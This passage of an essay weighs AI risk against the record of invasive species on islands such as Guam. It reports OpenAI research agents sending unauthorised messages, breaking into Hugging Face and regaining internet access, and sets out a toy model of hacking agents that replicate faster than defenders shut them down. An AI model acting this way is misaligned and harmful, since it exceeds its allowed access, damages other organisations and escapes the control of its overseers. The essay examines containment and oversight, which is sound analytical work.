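Researchers could test level 2 directly by measuring how people respond to errors. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* cites an older experiment in which people preferred a confident source until an error showed that its confidence was unjustified, then switched to a source whose confidence matched its accuracy. Researchers could give all participants the same messages, containing the same errors, but tell half of the participants that a person wrote them and the other half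 that an AI did. If people stopped trusting the person but went on trusting the AI, they would be naive about AI in particular. If they switched equally well in both cases, their vigilance would seem to work on AI once they had evidence to use.

### Pauses and promises

Level 3 is about whether a correct response is strong enough. OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face break-in is the clearest case so far of a company trying to contain its own systems.

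The company called the break-in a "warning shot". It isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed training its most advanced models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also moved resources towards safety. Boudry and Friederich would expect a dog breeder to respond similarly, by no longer breeding from a dog that bites.

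In September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it strengthened its controls and had teams of AI agents try to break them.

The two pauses show that a company can act on a warning before anyone is badly hurt, even when acting slows its own work. But the September incident happened after the first round of improvements, so those were not enough. The second round is harder to judge. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production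 safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Neither pause tested Hendrycks's worry that people may become too dependent on an AI to switch it off, because delaying a training run mainly inconveniences the developer and its investors. The pauses also don't show what OpenAI would have done if a competitor had been about to overtake it, or what other companies would do after a similar warning.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, covers more of the industry. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Signing is voluntary, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's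 AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and doesn't appear to apply to the rest of the industry, though the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies.

The companies agreed to their first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also said they would aim to have the board committees meet by that date.

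The accord shows that companies and a government could agree on shared promises in response to a warning, 80 days after the Hugging Face break-in began. It doesn't show that the promises will contain a threat. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the accord lets the company decide what to do about it. A better test will come when a signatory has to delay a profitable product because of an audit.

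Containment would clearly be too weak if people identified a dangerous system and ordered it to stop, but it kept running because it evaded the order or because its users couldn't do without it. A long series of escapes, each following a repair, would also suggest that containment is too weak. People could test containment before a disaster by holding drills in which an operator switches off a widely used system and measures how long that takes, or by letting outsiders attack the controls after each repair.

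Not every failure to act would be naivety, though. A government might fully understand a danger and still do nothing because it expected rival countries to keep developing AI. The remedy for that is an agreement between rivals, which more knowledge about AI would not produce.

### Learning from words while AI changes

The biggest difference between people and island animals is that people can learn about a threat from a description. Bettongs had to live with cats to learn about them, and minnows had to smell injured minnows. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, any company could learn from the attack that same day without being attacked itself. The organisations that OpenAI contacted could also check their own systems.

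Language can also improve some skills quickly. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people correctly identified 42% of AI images and 78% of real ones. After seeing a few examples, they identified 56% and 82%. Both figures rose, so people had become better at telling the two apart and weren't just calling more images fake. Average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%, a useful gain for very little training, but people still made many mistakes.

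Other skills hardly improve. Training people to spot machine-written text raised their accuracy only to about 55% in a study that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites, and the text came from GPT-3, a much older model. Pavão's participants gained little from repeated attempts. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy declined after about 30 items as people tired and called more items fake. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* cites a 2021 study in which neither making people aware of deepfakes nor offering them money helped them detect the fakes.

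AI also changes while people are learning. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents sent their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed 60 days later, on 11 July. On 8 July, the company finished rebuilding a system the agents had misused, and the agents regained internet access the same day. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

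What matters is how long a lesson takes to reach the people who need it compared with how long it stays useful. Suppose that a lesson takes L days to arrive, and that C days after people first need it, AI has changed enough to make it useless. The share of that period in which the lesson protects them is

1 − L ÷ C

if L is less than C, and zero otherwise. Take an invented value of 120 days for C. Hugging Face knew about its intruder within five days, so a lesson that travelled as fast would protect people for about 96% of the period. A lesson that took 83 days, as OpenAI's email to the Australian government did, would protect them for about 31%. If AI changed twice as fast, so that C was 60 days, the slow lesson would arrive too late to help at all, while the fast one would still work for 92% of the time.

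C differs between lessons. In the portrait study, the clues people reported using included hands and fingers, strange writing and overly perfect lighting. Each clue works only until developers correct the fault. By contrast, someone who gets an urgent call, apparently from a relative, asking for money can ring back on a number they already have, and this works however good voice clones become. Like the general cues that Sih and colleagues describe, this general defence causes false alarms, since most of the calls it checks will be genuine.

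Institutions have more reason than individuals to prefer general defences, because they learn more slowly. The accord's minimum controls are due 204 days after the Hugging Face break-in began. A rule that takes that long is of little use if it depends on the faults of one generation of models. The accord's requirements for controls and audits are general enough to outlast several generations, but the auditors will have to keep updating their tests. They will also have to keep checking through long periods when nothing goes wrong, which is when Hendrycks expects companies to drop the checks.

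## What odds the island record gives

Ten of Guam's twelve native forest birds disappeared, so one could put a species' chance of disappearing after a disastrous newcomer arrives at 83%. That figure depends heavily on the class of cases:

| Class of cases | Count | Share | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam's native forest birds | 10 of 12 species disappeared | 83% | 5 to 1 |
| Guam's native breeding birds, up to 1998 | 12 of 22 species disappeared because of the snake | 55% | 1.2 to 1 |
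| Extinct and endangered land vertebrates on islands | 651 of 2,656 populations disappeared | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| All prey of introduced predators, continents included | no reliable count | unknown | unknown |
| Established introduced species of every kind | at least 218 of about 37,000 caused a known local extinction | 0.6% | 1 to 170 |

The two Guam figures differ mainly because they cover different birds. *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems* (Fritts and Rodda, 1998) sorts the island's 22 native breeding birds by habitat and by the likely cause of each loss. By its count, the snake had eliminated 12 of the 22 as breeding birds by 1998. The more common count of 13, or 59%, adds the Mariana crow, which disappeared later. Fritts and Rodda don't blame the snake for another four losses, which include a duck that lost its wetlands and a seabird that stopped breeding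 before the snake arrived. Without those four species, the snake had eliminated 12 of 18 by 1998, or 67%. Counting severe declines as well as disappearances would give 94%, because Wiles and colleagues found that the snake had severely affected 17 of 18 native species.

Island birds that met introduced predators are the natural next class, but nobody seems to have tracked all of them. The closest substitute is the 25% from McCreless and colleagues, which also covers mammals, reptiles and amphibians. That figure is inflated because their data include only extinct or endangered species. If an archipelago had 100 populations, of which 10 disappeared, 30 became endangered and 60 thrived, the real loss would be 10%, but a list without the thriving populations would show 10 out of 40, or 25%.

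Other features of the data make the danger look smaller. About 27% of the islands had no introduced mammals, and losses from before 1500 aren't included. The model also predicted that between 475 and 896 of the surviving populations would disappear without further conservation work, bringing the total loss to between 42% and 58%. New Zealand's figures provide a rough check because they cover all native birds. The country has lost 40–50% of its bird species, more than half of them to introduced mammals, so those mammals wiped out at least a fifth of the original species.

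Adding the continents should lower the share, though nobody can say by how much. *Biological invasions on islands*, a factsheet from IPBES, the international body that assesses biodiversity research for governments, reports that 90% of documented global extinctions in which invasive species were a major cause happened on islands. Continents would therefore add few extinctions but many exposed populations. Local extinctions make up 9% of the documented effects of invasive species on islands and 4% on mainlands. Those percentages aren't odds of extinction, because they leave out populations that lived beside a newcomer with no reported effect.

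The last row of the table counts introduced species instead of their victims. It comes from IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*, which attributes 1,215 documented local extinctions to at least 218 introduced species, or between five and six each on average. The brown tree snake counts once in this row, however many birds it wiped out. The 37,000 species also include plants and insects that could not have preyed on birds.

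### The tens rule and its critics

The 37,000 species are only those that established themselves. The best-known estimate of how many fail is the tens rule, which Williamson and Brown proposed in 1986. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, divide it into three steps. About 10% of the species that people transport beyond their native range reach the wild, about 10% of those establish themselves, and about 10% of established species become invasive, meaning they spread widely or become pests. By this rule, about 1% of the species that reach the wild become invasive.

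Jeschke and colleagues reviewed 74 tests of the tens rule. They counted a test in its favour if between 5% and 20% of species passed a step, and against it if more than 25% did. That standard is generous, because two steps at 5% give 0.25% overall and two at 20% give 4%, sixteen times as much. Even so, the rule had less support than several other leading ideas about invasions.

Mammals and birds succeed far more often than the rule predicts. The table combines the rule with averages from Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*:

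| Group | Established themselves | Became invasive once established | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Birds | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| Mammals | 79% | 63% | 50% |

Reptiles, including snakes, succeed at the first step, establishing a population, about as often as birds. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) covers 560 successful reptile introductions and 641 failed ones, a success rate of 47%.

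Jeschke found no significant relation between a newcomer's success and the size of the island or continent. If that is right, islands suffer more because of what newcomers do to native animals, not because newcomers settle there more easily. But he had no worldwide data on how many animals people had released each time, and this gap could hide a real difference.

In *Systematic and persistent bias against invasion science*, Simberloff, Bortolus and colleagues (2024) call the tens rule a "zombie idea", one that survives despite plenty of evidence against it. They say the harmful share of introduced species is far above 1%, and cite a rough estimate of 50% for vertebrates. IPBES's *Media Release* gives 14% as the share of introduced vertebrates known to be invasive. Biologists have never assessed most introduced species, and some stay rare for a long time before they suddenly spread, which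 may explain part of the gap.

The number of failures is uncertain too. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out that biologists usually know nothing about unsuccessful introductions. If they had recorded only one in eight of the failed reptile introductions, the actual number of failures would be 5,128, and the success rate would drop from 47% to about 10%, as the tens rule predicts.

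Becoming invasive is also a much less extreme outcome than exterminating another species. If half of all introduced species established themselves, the 0.6% in the first table would mean that about 0.3% of introductions led to a known local extinction. If only a tenth established themselves, the figure would be about 0.06%.

### Twelve birds and one snake

If the fates of Guam's twelve forest birds were independent, like coin tosses, ten losses would be fairly informative. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of loss would run from about 52% to 98%. But all twelve species faced the same snakes on the same island, and the same lizards kept those snakes fed. Statisticians can estimate how many independent cases such a sample is worth:

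n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases and r measures how closely their outcomes are correlated, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Twelve birds are equivalent to about 1.8 independent cases if r is 0.5, and to only one if r is 1. Nobody can measure r for Guam by running the invasion again, and Fritts and Rodda write that species introductions in general "cannot be replicated".

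Victims from other islands add less evidence than their number suggests, because the same few predators recur. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* covers 17,313 cases in which an introduced mammal shared an island with a highly threatened population. In 3,990 of these cases (23%), researchers knew or suspected that the mammal did harm. Eight kinds of mammal, including cats, dogs, pigs and three species of rat, accounted for 83% of those 3,990 cases.

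Thousands of victims can therefore provide a lot of evidence about cats and rats but little about a different kind of newcomer. A forecast about AI needs a sample with many kinds of newcomer, and the island record has few.

### Why bad outcomes are easier to find

Writers choose Guam as an example because it ended so badly. Hardly anyone would choose one of the 641 reptile introductions that failed, although the records contain more failures than successes.

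Biologists also study some introduced species more than others. Sun, Everts and colleagues say in *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions* that risk assessments generally focus on species already known to be invasive somewhere, and that only about 10% of introduced species have documented ecological effects. If harmful species attract more study, well-studied cases will overstate the average harm done by introduced species. But some of the other 90% may be doing harm that nobody has measured.

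Pereyra and colleagues argue that research on introduced species is biased as a whole. They scored the opening sections of 300 papers and judged that 66% presented the species only as a problem. Simberloff and colleagues reply that opening sections are where researchers explain why a topic matters, and that estimates of harm have risen because there is more evidence. This is a good defence of the findings on each species, but it helps less with calculating odds, because researchers can study the harmful species first even if they are right about every species they study.

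The record also leaves out many early losses. Fritts and Rodda report that Rota lost 13 of 22 bird species around the time people settled there. If Guam had a similar history, its 22 remaining species had already survived one wave of newcomers, and a count that started with the first settlers would show heavier losses.

### Losing one island or the whole species

Most of the birds that disappeared from Guam still live elsewhere. Some live in the Northern Mariana Islands, according to Guampedia's *Native Forest Birds of Guam*. Under Fritts and Rodda's 1998 classification, the Guam flycatcher was the only forest bird species that the snake had driven to extinction everywhere. That is one of twelve species, or 8%, whereas 83% disappeared from the island. Classifying Guam's lost subspecies as separate species would raise the extinction figure.

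The more relevant percentage for people depends on how far the danger could spread. Birds on neighbouring islands were safe because the snake had not established itself there. If AI did damage in only one region, people elsewhere would also survive, and the extirpation percentage would be the wrong measure of the risk of human extinction. If it could reach people everywhere, extirpation and extinction would be the same.

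### Whether people fall within the sample

Odds from past cases are reliable only for new cases that resemble them. Half the islands that McCreless and colleagues studied were smaller than 9.7 square kilometres, and Earth's land area is about 15 million times that. Most of the highly threatened populations in the study of harmful mammals belonged to species found on a single island, whereas humans live on every continent. Guam had fewer than 20 Mariana crows by 1998, while there are about eight billion humans.

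The link between island size and risk differs among groups of animals. McCreless and colleagues found that flying birds and flightless mammals were at greater risk on smaller islands, while reptiles, amphibians, bats and flightless birds were at greater risk on larger ones. They suggest that larger islands may have suffered more from human activity or had more thorough surveys. Neither pattern is a sound basis for estimating the risk to a species that occupies a whole planet, or for assuming that its wide range makes it safe.

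Large numbers and a wide range protect a species because one storm or a few bad breeding seasons are unlikely to wipe it out. Even a disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million. But abundance does not guarantee survival. North America's passenger pigeon numbered in the billions before people hunted it to extinction.

A wide range helps a species partly because a new predator needs time to cross it. The brown tree snake took up to about 20 years to reach the northern tip of Guam, 35 kilometres from the harbour. Software can cross the world in seconds, so distance would give people much less time than it gave Guam's birds. Distance might still protect people from an AI that needed machines or human helpers in each place to do harm.

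### Choosing a class by what did the killing

Each side in the argument about AI can find a reference class that suits it. People who are alarmed can cite Guam's forest birds or the extinct upright apes mentioned by the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, while those who are less worried can cite the tens rule or, like Boudry, the many predators that never finish off their prey. Both sides may have counted correctly, so checking their counts won't settle the argument.

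A better test is whether the cases in the class share the cause of the deaths. Fritts and Rodda used this kind of reasoning to decide what had harmed the pelagic gecko on Guam. The gecko declined while the snake was on the island, so a careless count would include it among the snake's victims. But it also disappeared from Saipan and Tinian and survived on Rota, and none of those three islands had snakes. Introduced shrews had reached Guam, Saipan and Tinian but not Rota, so shrews are the more likely cause.

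Fritts and Rodda find some support for several causes of Guam's wider collapse, including the native animals' lack of shared evolutionary history with the snake and the snake's access to other food. They stress that much of this food was introduced prey, which had evolved with such predators and could maintain its numbers while native species died out.

The snake on Guam killed its victims by eating them, which AI doesn't do to people. The snake could also survive without its victims, while AI for now depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Guam's 83% therefore fails the test today. It would come closer to passing if AI could get power, chips and repairs without human help and could harm people in ways they couldn't escape.

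The tens rule doesn't give reliable odds for AI either. Introduced species often fail because too few individuals arrive, the climate doesn't suit them or they can't find food. AI faces few of these problems while people build its data centres, supply its power and replace its broken parts, so most of the failures behind the 1% figure are poor evidence that AI would fail.

The odds depend heavily on how broadly one describes the cause of past disasters. No past case resembles AI if the cause is "a snake ate the eggs", whereas almost every disaster resembles it if the cause is "the newcomer could do something that the incumbent couldn't counter", a description that by definition fits only disasters. A useful description has to cover cases that ended well too, and both sides of the debate would need to agree on it before looking up the outcomes.

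### Using ecological models instead of counts

Ecologists can also study the conditions under which a newcomer becomes dangerous, without first choosing which past cases to count. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose assessing AI risk with indicators derived from theoretical ecology. They illustrate the method with three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems, and discuss the limitations of their analysis and its relevance to AI governance.

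Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, take a similar approach to a narrower problem. They consider AI agents that break into computers in order to run more agents, and ask when such a population would keep growing. In each round a fraction μ of the agents disappears, for example because defenders shut them down. The N remaining agents work together on one attempt to gain more computers, with a chance p(N) of success. If they succeed, they add κ new agents for each existing one. The average change per round is

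N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

The population grows only if p(N) is greater than μ ÷ κ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 0.2 and κ is 0.5, so the agents need a success rate above 40%. The population shrinks by 5% a round if 500 agents succeed 30% of the time, but grows by 5% if 1,000 agents succeed 50% of the time, even though no single agent is more capable.

Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites 744 failures among 1,466 recorded bird introductions, which the effect may help explain. But the threshold can be very low or absent. Five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and their descendants spread across Europe in less than 30 years. Guam's snakes descend from ten or fewer founders.

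If Crawley and Tanaka are right, safety tests on a few agents could miss a danger that appears only in a larger group. They recommend enlarging the group gradually in a controlled environment while measuring how its hacking ability grows. Developers would have to repeat the measurements for each new generation of models, because more capable agents might need fewer partners to start growing.

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't intend it to make precise predictions. It assumes the agents never run short of computers to take over, and that each agent is no more likely to be caught in a large group than in a small one. If either assumption is wrong, growth could slow or stop. The model also covers only the number of agents, not the harm they would do to people. Similarly, a correct forecast of snake numbers on Guam would not have predicted which birds disappeared, because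 that also depended on where the birds nested.
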